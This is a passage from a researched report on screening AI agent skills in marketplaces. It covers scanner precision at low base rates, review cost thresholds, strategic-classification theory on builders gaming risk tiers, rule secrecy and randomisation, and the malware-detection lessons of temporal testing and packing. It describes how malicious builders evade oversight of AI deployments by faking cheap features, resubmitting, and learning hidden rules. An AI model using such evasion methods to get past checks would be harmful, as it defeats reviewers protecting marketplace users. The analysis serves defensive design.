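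Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 confirmed cases and judged only 95 to be clearly malicious, or 0.1% of the original collection. The 157 cases are a lower bound only if the confirmations are right.

These doubts affect what share of the pipeline's flags are wrong, but most are wrong whether the base rate is 0.1% or 4%. Precision would be 1% at the lower rate and about 30% at the higher one.

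### Marketplaces that flag up to half of their skills

Marketplaces' own figures suggest that false alarms on this scale are already common. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) collected 238,180 different skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. In March 2026, ClawHub marked 46.8% of its skills as suspicious, Skills.sh 23% and SkillsDirectory 6%.

A high flag rate limits precision when few skills are malicious. If ClawHub flags 46.8% of its skills and 0.16% are malicious, at most 0.34% of the flags can be right, even if the scanners miss nothing. The maximum is 0.7% for Skills.sh and 2.7% for SkillsDirectory. ClawHub's base rate was probably higher than average, since attackers had placed hundreds of malicious skills there in a campaign uncovered that February. But even if 5% of its skills were malicious, about nine in ten flags would be wrong.

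The scanners also disagreed about which skills to flag. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five of them on the 27,111 Skills.sh skills that all five had scanned. Of these skills, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 by only one, and 33 by all five. Scanners that look for different dangers will disagree even when each is right, so the low overlap doesn't prove that the flags were false. But the number of skills a marketplace flags would depend heavily on its rule. It would flag 31% of these skills if one scanner's flag were enough, and 0.12% if all five had to agree.

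Grouping skills by repository (a project folder on GitHub) inflates the flag rate further, because larger repositories have more chances to trigger an alarm. At least one marketplace scanner flagged 19% of the skills on Skills.sh, but 46% of repositories contained at least one flagged skill. Among repositories with widely installed skills, the share was 61%. ARC's maximum rule has a similar effect, since one mistaken answer out of twelve can raise the tier.

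Holzbauer and colleagues then tested whether a skill's repository could explain its high risk rating. A skill that reads passwords looks alarming alone, but makes sense inside a password manager's repository. They randomly sampled 3,000 pairs of a skill and its repository, using only skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model analyser had rated as high risk, and could download 2,887 of the pairs. A language model compared each skill with the repository's documentation and code, and looked for signs that the repository itself was malicious. Of the 2,887 pairs, 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

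If those 15 are the truly malicious ones, the two scanners together had a precision of about half a percent, which is in the range that the formula gives for the two scanners in the table. But the study can't establish that, for several reasons:

- There was no reliable list of malicious skills to compare the results with.
- Two researchers checked 20 repositories by hand. All 18 that were still online looked benign, but a sample that small is compatible with up to 15% being malicious.
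- The sample left out ClawHub, which had the highest flag rate, because its skills have no GitHub repository to read.
- The language model saw at most 200 lines of the skill's instructions and the project's introduction, and 100 lines from each of three other files.
- The 15 cases are those in which the skill fits its repository and the repository looks suspicious. A malicious skill placed in a harmless project would not be among them.

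The builder also controls the repository. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could make the documentation and code look benign. Their method is therefore best at clearing honest builders, who have no reason to disguise a project. Its 0.52% figure is not an estimate of how many malicious skills remain.

### When a review is worth its cost

Low precision doesn't by itself make triage a waste of money. If a missed deployment could do enough damage, a reviewer should open hundreds of harmless ones to find it. To work out where the balance lies, let M be the average harm from a missed malicious deployment, R the cost of one review, and D the cost to an honest builder of waiting for it. If a review always reveals malice, the expected cost of triage per deployment is:

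cost = π(1 − r)M + (πr + (1 − π)f)R + (1 − π)fD

The three terms are the cost of misses, reviews and delays. For a single deployment, let p be the probability that it is malicious, given everything triage has found. A review prevents expected harm of pM, and costs R plus an expected delay of (1 − p)D. It is therefore worth doing when:

p > (R + D) / (M + D)

The next table again assumes 100,000 skills, 160 of them malicious, and uses invented prices of $60 per hour of review and $20 per delay.

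| Policy | Malicious skills missed | Reviews | Total cost if a miss costs $10,000 | Total cost if a miss costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 160 | 0 | $1.6 million | $16.0 million |
| Review the default scanner's flags | 14 | 55,058 | $4.5 million | $5.8 million |
| Review the pipeline's flags | 24 | 8,456 | $0.9 million | $3.1 million |
| Review everything | 0 | 100,000 | $8.0 million | $8.0 million |

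If a miss costs $10,000, reviewing a skill is worthwhile when the probability that it is malicious exceeds 0.8%. Of the skills the pipeline flags, 1.6% are malicious, so they are worth reviewing. Only 0.27% of the skills the default scanner flags are malicious, and reviewing them all would cost a marketplace more than doing nothing. It would catch ten more malicious skills than reviewing the pipeline's flags, but would take 46,600 more reviews.

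If a miss costs $100,000, the threshold falls to 0.08%, and flags from either scanner are worth reviewing. Even a skill picked at random is worth reviewing, since it has a 0.16% chance of being malicious. A skill in the pipeline's low tier is not, because only 24 of the 91,544 skills there (0.026%) are malicious. In this case, the pipeline saves money mainly by identifying skills that reviewers can skip.

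The harm from a miss varies widely, from almost nothing for a skill that nobody installs to the $3.92 million that Erbacher gives as the average cost of a successful cyberattack. A team with too few reviewers should therefore rank its flags by the product of p and M rather than by suspicion alone. Suspicion is an estimate of p, and a hazard score such as ARC's or AgentRiskBOM's gives some indication of M. This ranking can put a mildly suspicious agent with access to customers' payments ahead of a very suspicious one that can only read public web pages.

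Two of the formula's assumptions favour triage. It assumes that reviewers catch every malicious skill they open, but they may start to skim when they see 61 harmless skills for each malicious one. If they catch only half, each review prevents half as much harm. The formula also assumes that enough staff are available. At an hour each, the pipeline's 8,456 reviews would keep about five people busy for a year.

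A cheap automated check between the scan and the review can reduce both problems. Holzbauer and colleagues spent about one cent per skill on reading its repository context, so checking all 55,058 of the default scanner's flags would cost around $530. To cut the pipeline's false-positive rate to 0.14%, a further check would have to clear about 98% of the benign skills the pipeline flagged without clearing the malicious ones. That is difficult if both checks make the same mistakes. For instance, both are likely to flag a legitimate tool for testing passwords.

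### Why a low tier that is 99.84% benign proves nothing

When attacks are rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, however poor the detector. Axelsson called this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. In a marketplace where 99.84% of all skills are benign, flagging nothing would produce a low tier that is 99.84% benign, and so would sorting the skills at random, on average. A marketplace that reports this figure for its low tier has therefore not shown that its triage works.

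If triage flagged nobody, the low tier would be 99.84% benign, and either the default scanner or the pipeline would raise that only to 99.97%. Overall accuracy is even more misleading. It is 99.84% for flagging nobody, 91.7% for the pipeline and 45% for the default scanner, so a manager who chose by accuracy would switch triage off. Erbacher objects to accuracy for this reason, arguing that correctly ignoring a harmless event has no value in security and should not count as much as catching an attack.

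The number of malicious deployments in the low tier is more informative. The pipeline leaves 24 there, compared with 160 if triage flags nobody. But this count gives every miss the same weight, even though misses are not equal when builders game triage.

Suppose ten of the 160 malicious skills come from careful builders and would each cause $1 million of harm, while the other 150 would cause $10,000 each. At first, the pipeline catches 85% of each group. Then the careful builders learn to get their skills into a low tier, and nothing else changes.

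| | Before gaming | After gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Low tier that is benign | 99.97% | 99.96% |
| Precision | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Recall, counting skills | 85% | 80% |
| Recall, weighted by harm | 85% | 11% |
| Expected harm from misses | $1.7 million | $10.2 million |

The harm from misses grows sixfold, while the figures a marketplace is likely to publish hardly change. Recall falls by five percentage points, which is too little to notice in a test with 80 malicious samples.

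The example assumes that the most harmful builders are also the best at hiding, which may not be true of every attacker. But disguise lowers recall in practice. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports that a scanner that reads each skill's full contents found 62% of 131 confirmed malicious skills and 90% of the conspicuous ones. It must therefore have found fewer than half of the 82 hidden ones.

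Averages can also hide a change in who the malicious builders are. In an experiment with Android apps, Arp and colleagues first tested a malware detector on benign apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese stores. When they used malicious apps from Google's store instead, the detector's recall fell from 96% to 85%, but its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The detector had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from, and nobody in the experiment was trying to evade it. Benign apps outnumbered malicious ones by only ten to one. Among agent skills, where the ratio is closer to 600 to one, the same loss of recall would lower accuracy by about 0.02 percentage points.

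Recall can also depend mostly on a few prolific publishers. *MalSkillBench* (2026) includes 703 malicious skills from public marketplaces, and 81% of them came from two accounts. A scanner that recognised only those two accounts' skills would have a recall of 81% on this collection but miss every other malicious publisher. Measuring the share of malicious publishers caught, as well as the share of skills, would expose that weakness.

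## What the theory of strategic classification predicts

The example of the ten careful builders assumed that they would learn to reach the low tier. Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning theory, explains when this would be worthwhile for them. It studies classifiers whose subjects know something about the rule and change their features to get a better result. These subjects are usually loan applicants and students, who differ from malicious builders in ways that matter for triage.

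### A game in two moves

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books at home to choose its students. Once parents find out, they can buy books that no one reads, and the number no longer predicts much. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game between two players, Jury and Contestant.

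Jury moves first and publishes a rule f, which gives +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) for any set of features. Contestant has true features x, sees the rule, and presents whichever features y maximise

f(y) − c(x, y)

where c(x, y) is the cost of changing x into y. Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so Contestant makes the change only if it costs less than 2, and stays put if it costs exactly 2. Jury's payoff is the share of subjects that the rule classifies correctly after they have responded, judged by what they were before. In triage, Jury is the marketplace or regulator, Contestant is the builder, and acceptance is the low tier.

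Since Jury can predict the response, it should choose the rule that will be most accurate on the data the rule provokes, which may not be the most accurate rule on past data. How hard that rule is to find depends on the costs. Hardt and colleagues call costs separable if they have the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function, which assigns a cost to every set of features. Contestant's cost of changing features is the cost of the new set minus the cost of the current one, or zero if the difference is negative. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books.

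For separable costs, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to Jury's best possible payoff, given enough labelled examples. The algorithm finds a single cut-off on price. Contestant can move for free between feature sets with the same price, so Jury gains nothing by telling them apart. Anyone less than 2 units below the cut-off will move up to it, so Jury sets it 2 units above the point where it wants to divide people.

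When builders try to look low-risk, a risk score should weight features by how hard they are to fake rather than by how well they predicted harm in the past. A phrase in a skill's description may deserve almost no weight even if it was last year's best predictor, because anyone can rewrite it.

For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get close to the best payoff, where "close" means within a margin that shrinks as the population grows. This holds even if Jury already knows every subject's correct label and costs behave like ordinary distances. The problem is hard because accepting one set of features attracts everyone who can reach it at low cost, honest or not, so Jury has to judge combinations of acceptances together. If there are k separable ways to make a change and Contestant uses the least costly one,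 the algorithm still works, but its running time grows exponentially with k. The hardness result is about the worst case, so one marketplace's problem may still be easy, but it rules out an efficient general method for features that builders can fake in many unrelated ways.

Hardt and colleagues tested the algorithm on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They roughly estimated what it would cost a spammer to change each of 15 features. Removing a link or phone number loses revenue, for instance, while changing the number of words costs a tenth as much. They then simulated the spammers' responses using true costs that differed from the estimates given to the algorithm. The algorithm's classifier beat a standard one even when spammers gamed only a little. So the method can tolerate moderately wrong cost estimates, but the experiment can't show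 that real spammers respond this way, because the responses were simulated.

### Where to draw the review line

In an invented example of the model applied to triage, risk scores run from 0 to 9, with one builder at each score except 5. The five builders at 0 to 4 are honest, and the four at 6 to 9 are harmful. Triage reviews every builder who scores 5 or more, which separates the two groups perfectly as long as nobody games the score.

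Now suppose each point of change costs 1, and the low tier is worth 3 to every builder. The harmful builder at 6 spends 2 to get down to 4. The one at 7 would have to spend 3 to gain 3, so it stays at 7. The marketplace can respond by moving the review line.

| Scores reviewed | Harmful systems in the low tier | Honest systems flagged | Points that honest builders spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
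| 4 or more | 0 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 1 |
| 3 or more | 0 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 3 |
| 2 or more | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 3 |

A line at 4 barely works, because the harmful builder at 6 would break even by passing it. A line at 3 leaves a margin of one point, but the honest builders at 3 and 4 now have to spend something to reach the low tier. A line at 2 is too strict, because the honest builder at 4 would have to spend 3 to gain 3 and accepts a review instead.

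If the low tier is worth 8 to harmful builders and still 3 to honest ones, the only way to keep every harmful system out is to review everything. All four harmful builders get past a line at 5, 4 or 3. With a line at 1, two of them still get through, and triage flags two honest builders who can't justify the expense.

The general condition is short. Let g be the highest honest score and h the lowest harmful one, and let V_G and V_H be what the low tier is worth to each group, in points. If t is the highest score that gets the low tier, harmful builders stay out when h − t ≥ V_H, and honest ones can afford to get in when g − t < V_G. Some t satisfies both only if

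V_H − V_G < h − g

The scale must also be long enough that V_H is no greater than h. In the example, the gap between the groups is 2. The groups stay separated if harmful builders value the low tier at 4 points, but not if they value it at 5.

The theory of strategic classification predicts that a feature stays informative only where harmful builders would lose more by faking it than they would gain. A builder who lowers one ARC answer from 3 to 2 gives up almost nothing, so the answer is informative only about people who had no reason to lie. A data thief who gave up every route by which data can leave could not steal the data, so those routes are a much better feature than the stated purpose. But triage has to observe the routes directly, because a builder can misstate them on a form as easily as the purpose.

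A marketplace can also make gaming harder by sending unclear cases to a person. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) analyses a case with features spread evenly from −2 to 2, where subjects above a line at 0 are qualified and anyone can move up to a distance K. Without manual review, every unqualified subject within K of the line gets across it, and the error rate is K/4. With manual review, the classifier decides automatically only on subjects at least K away from the line, so no unqualified subject can cross the whole band sent to review. For K up to 2, the expected loss falls to cK/4, where c (less than 0.5) is the loss from a manual review relative to that from a mistake. If c is 0.3, the loss falls by 70%.

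The benefit disappears when changes are so easy that subjects can move more than 4, the full width of the range. The loss is then one half with or without manual review. Alkarmi and colleagues found that manual review can even increase gaming by unqualified subjects when changes are moderately difficult.

### What a stricter line costs honest builders

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measures the burden on honest subjects by "social burden", the average amount that a deserving subject would have to spend to be accepted, whether or not they choose to. In the example above, the social burden is 0 with a line at 5, 0.2 at 4, 0.6 at 3 and 1.2 at 2.

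Milli and colleagues assume that looking worse takes no effort and that looking better takes more effort the further one goes. Under these assumptions, they prove that if an institution starts with the rule that would be best if nobody gamed, any gain in accuracy against gaming increases the burden. The most accurate rule imposes the largest burden of all the rules worth considering. They conclude that an institution should usually choose a rule between these two.

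The trade-off is worse when malicious systems are rare. If there are 624 honest skills for each malicious one, as estimated earlier, and each group is spread evenly over its scores in the example, moving the line from 5 to 3 catches one more of every four malicious systems. For each extra catch, 4 × 624 = 2,496 honest builders would face an average burden of 0.6 points, or about 1,500 points in total. If a point took an hour of work at $60, that would be about $90,000, which would be worth spending to prevent $1 million of harm but not $10,000.

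Some edits that look like gaming improve triage. As *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) points out, changing features makes the classifier wrong only if the subject is unqualified. An honest builder who rewrites a vague description to escape an undeserved high tier makes the tiers more accurate. Since nearly all builders are honest, a marketplace that treated every edit after a flag as suspicious would mostly punish people for fixing its mistakes.

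Builders also differ in how easily they can adapt. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, study a single rule applied to two groups that it can't distinguish, one of which can change its features more easily. Their example is students who can afford coaching for an entrance exam and students who can't. Every sensible rule then accepts unqualified people only from the group that adapts more easily and rejects qualified people only from the other group. Hardt and colleagues' guarantee for separable costs, that Jury can get as close as it likes to the best possible payoff, doesn't apply here.

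Malicious builders may well be the group that can change their scores with less effort. A publisher who has put out hundreds of skills knows what gets flagged, while a hobbyist with one skill may never have read the rules. If each point took harmful builders in the example half as much effort, they would find it worthwhile to move up to twice as far. No cutoff would then separate the groups, even if the low tier were worth only 3 to everyone.

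Hu and colleagues found cases in which subsidizing the disadvantaged group left both groups worse off and benefited only the institution, because the institution tightened its rule in response. Similarly, a marketplace that gave honest newcomers free help with their forms could undo the benefit if it then made its review threshold stricter.

### When a better score means a safer system

The basic model assumes that changing a feature never changes the correct classification. Kleinberg and Raghavan dropped that assumption and let people put effort into becoming better qualified. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) allows for both faking and real improvement, since the same rule can encourage both at once.

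Whether a rule encourages improvement or gaming depends on the features it uses. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026), which builds on work by Miller, Milli and Hardt, distinguishes causal features from spurious ones, which were only correlated with the outcome in past data. People who change a causal feature can improve the outcome. When they change a spurious one, its relationship with the outcome shifts, and the rule gets worse.

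The retailer's agent has both kinds of feature. Its ability to send mail is causal, because an agent that can't send mail can't mail out customers' addresses. A tidy, well-written description is spurious, because it may have distinguished careful builders in the past but stops doing so once malicious builders write tidy descriptions too.

Causal features are useful even when they deter no one. If a thief actually removes the agent's mail access to get a lower tier, the agent is less dangerous and deserves a lower score, whatever the thief wanted. Removing the access both hampers the thief and reduces the risk because the scheme needed it. This applies only to the permission itself, not to what the builder declares about it.

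### Keeping the rule secret

A marketplace might keep its rule secret so that builders can't respond to it, but Hardt and colleagues doubted that the secrecy would last, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from past decisions.

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) examined what happens when subjects have to infer the rule used to classify them. The institution uses a rule f already designed to resist gaming. Subjects can't see f, so each learns an estimate f̂ from a sample of past decisions and responds to that. The "price of opacity" is the error rate when subjects respond to f̂ minus the error rate when they respond to f. If it is positive, the institution would have made fewer errors by publishing f.

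Small mistakes in subjects' estimate of the rule can have large effects, because subjects who game it stop as soon as they think they have crossed the threshold. If they place the threshold slightly too low, many of them stop just short of the real one. Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding the rule increases its error rate whenever the share of subjects whose result changes because it is hidden is more than twice the rule's error rate when it is public.

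They also simulated 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. Keeping the lending rule secret raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few past decisions, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. Among creditworthy applicants who had little information and would have got a loan under an open rule, secrecy denied loans to roughly half.

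Ghalme and colleagues prove that keeping a rule secret can only change a result from pass to fail. For a given rule, then, secrecy in this model never puts an extra harmful system in the low tier, but it sends more builders to review, most of them honest if most builders are. A lender that counts misses and false alarms equally should publish its rule. A marketplace that fears misses much more may reasonably keep its rule secret, provided its reviewers can handle the extra work.

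Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues reach a similar result in *Bayesian Strategic Classification* for subjects who share a belief about which rule is in force. Releasing nothing about the rule never lets through more unqualified subjects than publishing it does, but publishing it always minimises wrongful rejections.

Partial disclosure can beat both full disclosure and secrecy. In one example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, people above 1.9 are qualified, and raising a score by one point takes as much effort as acceptance is worth. The best published rule is a pass mark of 2. Everyone from 1 to 1.9 then games their score up to 2, so the rule is right only 55% of the time. Suppose the institution instead keeps the pass mark at 2 but announces only that it is either 1.8 or 2, and people think 1.8 is nine times as likely. Unqualified people then aim for 1.8 or stay where they are,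 and fail. Only qualified people are close enough to 2 to find the extra effort worthwhile, so the rule makes no mistakes.

This trick depends on a false belief that people will drop after watching a few decisions. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, simulated that process on credit-card fraud data, with subjects reporting their results to one another and 5% of the reports wrong. At first, a hidden fixed rule did at least as well as the alternatives. Within 100 pooled observations, the hidden rule was no more accurate than if everyone had known it from the start.

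In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) avoid the need for false beliefs by assuming that people prepare for the worst. For example, if a firm announces that its interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, cautious candidates prepare for both, and those who are good at only one may decide that it isn't worth the effort. Hikri and Rosenfeld found that an intermediate amount of ambiguity works best, because too much also discourages qualified people. But a builder who can open a new account after a rejection doesn't need to prepare for the worst.

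These results suggest disclosing some features and withholding others. A marketplace loses little by announcing that broad permissions raise the risk tier, because a harmful builder who needs them can't easily give them up, and honest builders can respond by requesting narrower ones. Secrecy protects only the signals that are easy to change, such as suspicious wording, and a marketplace should expect to replace those.

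### Choosing the rule at random

A marketplace can also publish several rules and pick one at random for each decision, which leaves no secret rule for builders to discover. Suppose a builder loses 2 points for each feature it fakes and gains 3 points from a low tier. If triage always checks the same feature, a harmful builder can fake that feature, get the low tier and come out 1 point ahead. If triage instead picks one of two features by coin toss, faking only one gives the builder an even chance of the low tier, which is worth 1.5 points on average, less than the 2 points it loses. Faking both guarantees the low tier, but the builder loses 4 points to gain 3.

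Checking both features every time would also deter this builder, but it would flag every honest builder who looks bad on either one. The coin flags those builders only half the time. But if the low tier is worth 8, the harmful builder fakes both features, and the coin makes no difference.

Geary and Gouk prove that the best random mixture of rules is never worse than the best single rule, because a single rule is a mixture in which one rule has all the probability. In their tests, mixing two decision trees improved accuracy by up to 13 percentage points on the fraud data, 8 on consumer credit records and 15 on housing data, depending on how hard gaming was. Mixing helped only when gaming was moderately hard. When it was very hard nobody did it, and when it took almost no effort neither the mixture nor the single rule did better than guessing. Mixing more than two rules added little.

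*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) weighs the drawbacks of randomness against the gain from less gaming. Two identical deployments may get different tiers, which the unlucky builder will reasonably call unfair. The arithmetic also holds only if a builder submits once. A builder with an even chance of passing each time has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three tries. The marketplace can prevent this by reusing the same random draw for every resubmission, if it can recognise the builder behind a new account.

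Theorists have also asked whether an institution should reveal the result of the draw. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) finds that revealing it helps when the institution and its subjects want partly the same thing, because the institution can then steer their behavior. Hiding it works better against a pure adversary. Triage involves both cases at once, because honest builders would rather have the right tier but a few malicious ones want the wrong one.

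### Retraining on data that the rule has changed

Marketplaces can update their rules as builders adapt. Each rule changes the population, and therefore the data used to train the next rule. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt call this general problem performative prediction. A rule is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same rule.

The example with a low tier worth 3 to everyone shows how retraining can alternate between a line that stops gaming and one that allows it. With a line at 5, the harmful builder at 6 presents a score of 4. The marketplace discovers this and lowers the line to 4. The harmful builder stops gaming and goes back to 6, while the honest builder at 4 moves down to 3. The new data contain no sign of the gaming that the stricter line prevented, with honest systems at 3 or below and harmful ones at 6 or above. A standard method would therefore put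 the line halfway between the two groups, at 4.5, which lets scores of 4 through again, and the harmful builder goes back to presenting a 4.

The marketplace in the example learned whether each system was benign or malicious. Real marketplaces rarely check systems in the low tier, and may record every system they pass as benign. If the example marketplace does the same, and always sets the line halfway between the highest benign score and the lowest malicious score on record, its triage gets steadily worse.

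| Version of the rule | Scores reviewed | Harmful systems in the low tier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 or more | 1 of 4 |
| First retraining | 6 or more | 2 of 4 |
| Second retraining | 7 or more | 3 of 4 |
| Third retraining | 8 or more | 4 of 4 |

The marketplace records each harmful system that slips through as a safe system with a fairly high risk score, so the next version of the triage model, trained on those records, is more lenient. The marketplace's records show none of these mistakes.

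Hiding each new version of the rule doesn't solve the problem either. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study an institution that updates its rule as subjects arrive one at a time. Subjects can't see the current rule, so they respond to an average of past ones, in which each older rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. Hiding the rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. It can also multiply mistakes by the number of original profiles that subjects can disguise as the same one. When subjects respond to outdated rules, the institution finds it harder to infer their original profiles.

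These are worst cases for institutions that don't randomise, and a typical marketplace may do much better. But Shao and colleagues also assume, in the institution's favour, that some rule would classify everyone correctly after gaming and that the institution learns the truth after every decision. The first assumption fails in the worked example when harmful stakes are 8.

### Where malicious builders break the assumptions

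The positive results depend on the institution knowing how much each change costs. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm takes the cost function as an input, and Geary and Gouk assume a known cost that everyone shares. A bank can estimate what it takes to open another credit card, but a marketplace has little idea what a disguise costs a criminal. In the worked example, a line at 3 keeps harmful builders out of the low tier if that tier is worth 4 points to them, but not if it is worth 5, so underestimating its value by one point can let a harmful builder through. The costs may also fall quickly, because one builder can share a working disguise with others.

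Most of the models also assume that each subject responds only once. That fits a student who applies to a college once a year, but a publisher can submit a skill, see the result, change it and submit again. Every attempt reveals something about the rule, and a disguise that works once may work again with almost no extra work. The two accounts behind 81% of the malicious marketplace skills in MalSkillBench could reuse one disguise for hundreds of skills. What matters then is the effort per skill, which may be close to zero even if the first one took weeks.

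Honest and malicious builders differ most in what they stand to gain. In the basic model, acceptance is worth the same to everyone, and that value limits how far anyone will shift their score. An honest builder placed in the low tier gets a quicker release, perhaps by a few days. A malicious builder may gain access to thousands of customers' accounts, but gets none of it if a reviewer opens the files. V_H can therefore be many times V_G, while the gap h − g can't exceed the length of the scale.

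*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites recent evidence that human gaming departs substantially from the best response that the models assume. Some malicious builders will be careless, give up early or misjudge the rule, and triage will catch them even where the theory predicts that it can't. The builders it misses will tend to be patient and well informed.

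## What malware detection found when authors adapted

Malware authors have spent decades in the position of a harmful builder trying to look low-risk. They control every byte they publish, and they earn nothing from a program that a scanner stops. According to Microsoft, attackers usually test each new version offline against antivirus products and adjust it until it passes. Criminals sell services that make this easier.

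Malware scanners, like the people who review AI deployments, have limited time for each case. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues report in *When Malware is Packin’ Heat* (2020) that VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus products, was analysing over 680,000 new samples a day. *Analysis of Machine Learning Approaches to Packing Detection* (2021) points out that most detection engines don't have time to run every file, so they rely on static analysis and leave dynamic analysis to specialists who study new samples.

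Malware detection probably has the longest record of static classifiers facing authors who want their programs to look harmless. Researchers have millions of dated and labelled files, so they can train a detector on one year's malware, test it on malware from later years and measure how much its performance drops. AI deployments are too new for researchers to run the same kind of test on them.

### What happened when researchers put the files in order

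Malware researchers often report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which reaches 1 only if both are perfect. Published scores for Android malware classification had risen as high as 0.99, but Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) concluded in *TESSERACT* that the problem wasn't solved and that researchers had inflated the scores by the way they split their data.

Researchers usually test a malware detector by shuffling files from all years and setting some aside for testing. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so the detector has nearly always trained on a relative of each test file. Some of those relatives appeared later than the test file. In real use, a detector can train only on past files, and new families keep appearing.

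Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in the extended version of *TESSERACT*, measured how much malware detectors' scores fall when the test apps are newer than the training apps. They used 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious, and two detectors that read the same static features, such as permissions and function calls. Drebin is a linear model, which adds up a weight for each feature, and DeepDrebin is a neural network. With shuffled data, their F1 scores were 0.85 and 0.84. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years, the scores fell to 0.47 and 0.36. Shuffling the data and making 90% of it malicious raised both scores to 0.98, more than twice what either detector scored on the newer apps.

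Kan and colleagues propose three rules for a fair test. All training files must be older than all test files. Benign and malicious files must come from the same period, because a detector can otherwise score well by telling old software from new. The test data must also contain a realistic share of malware.

Gaming doesn't explain all of the drop from 0.85 to 0.47, because Android and ordinary apps also changed a lot in those years and would have made the detector less accurate anyway. Four years without retraining is also a severe test, but a detector can get worse within months, both missing more malware and producing more false positives. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, trained a detector on Windows programs that VirusTotal had scanned before late March 2013. At first it caught 68% of new malware with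 a false-positive rate of 0.9%. On programs from June 2014, it caught 47% of malware with a false-positive rate of 3.8%.

However, putting files in order doesn't make results comparable. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) tested five detectors on two collections of apps that follow the rules and cover the same years. All five scored higher on the same collection. The collections differed in where the apps came from, how the apps were dated and how many antivirus products had to flag an app before it counted as malware. The easier collection required 15 and the harder one 4, and a high threshold tends to leave only the obvious cases. Among the published datasets the paper surveyed, 95% broke at least three of its recommendations.

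Even the dates can be unreliable. Some datasets use a date stored in the app's own code, which the app's author can edit, so it is a declared feature. Chow and colleagues recommend using the date the market received the app.

Detectors still scored poorly in the most recent large test, *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026), which used 224,965 apps from Google's store, dated by upload. Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2021. To simulate a human analyst reviewing doubtful cases, they then updated the detectors every month with correct labels for the 400 apps where each detector's predictions were least certain, roughly one app in twelve. From July 2022 to December 2024, twelve established detectors had F1 scores between 0.24 and 0.44, with nobody attacking them, and the paper's best new design reached 0.48. These scores aren't directly comparable with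 Kan's, because *More Is Never Less* counted an app as malware if as few as two antivirus products had flagged it, which brings in harder and more doubtful cases.

A marketplace that buys a scanner for AI deployments should therefore ask when the test samples appeared and how the vendor labelled them. Even published research often handles these points poorly. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 security papers and found that each had at least three of ten common pitfalls, which include training on information that would not yet have been available in practice.

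### Packed files

Packing compresses or encrypts a program, which unpacks itself when it runs. Malware authors pack programs to hide code from scanners, and software companies do it to protect their intellectual property and prevent unlicensed copying. In three years of samples from one security vendor's customers, about 75% of malicious programs and up to 50% of benign ones were packed. These are minimum figures because packing can be hard to detect.

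Aghakhani and colleagues tested whether a static classifier can still learn anything useful from packed programs. They gathered 50,724 Windows programs, using sandbox runs to help establish which were malicious and which were packed. They then made 341,444 more by packing these programs with nine widely used packers and one of their own.

Aghakhani and colleagues trained a classifier only on unpacked benign programs and packed malicious ones, and it learned to detect packing. It flagged 23% of packed benign programs but only 2.6% of unpacked ones. In a more extreme experiment, they used benign training files packed with one group of packers and malicious ones packed with another. When they swapped the groups for the test, accuracy fell to between 0.01% and 13%, far worse than guessing.

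With the same mix of packers on both sides, the classifier did better than many experts would have expected. Even when every training file was packed, its false-positive rate was 12% and it missed 11% of malware. Packers leave some traces of the original program, and the classifier used them. But the traces needn't have anything to do with what the program does, and the classifier often failed outside the conditions it had trained in:

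- Faced with a packer missing from its training data, it wrongly flagged between 5% and 83% of benign programs, depending on the packer.
- After training on the files packed in the laboratory, it missed 42% of the packed malware collected from real use.
- When the packer encrypted the whole program, accuracy was 73%, mostly because the malicious files happened to be smaller. Without file size and a related measure of randomness, and with the other features chosen afresh, accuracy was 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

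Commercial products had the same weakness. In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues submitted 6,000 benign and 6,000 malicious packed files per packer to VirusTotal and examined the results from six engines that use machine learning on static features. Depending on the engine and packer, the engines flagged between 67% and 92% of the benign files and between 66% and 91% of the malicious ones. Recall was almost equal to the false-positive rate, so a flag on a packed file gave practically no indication of whether it was malicious.

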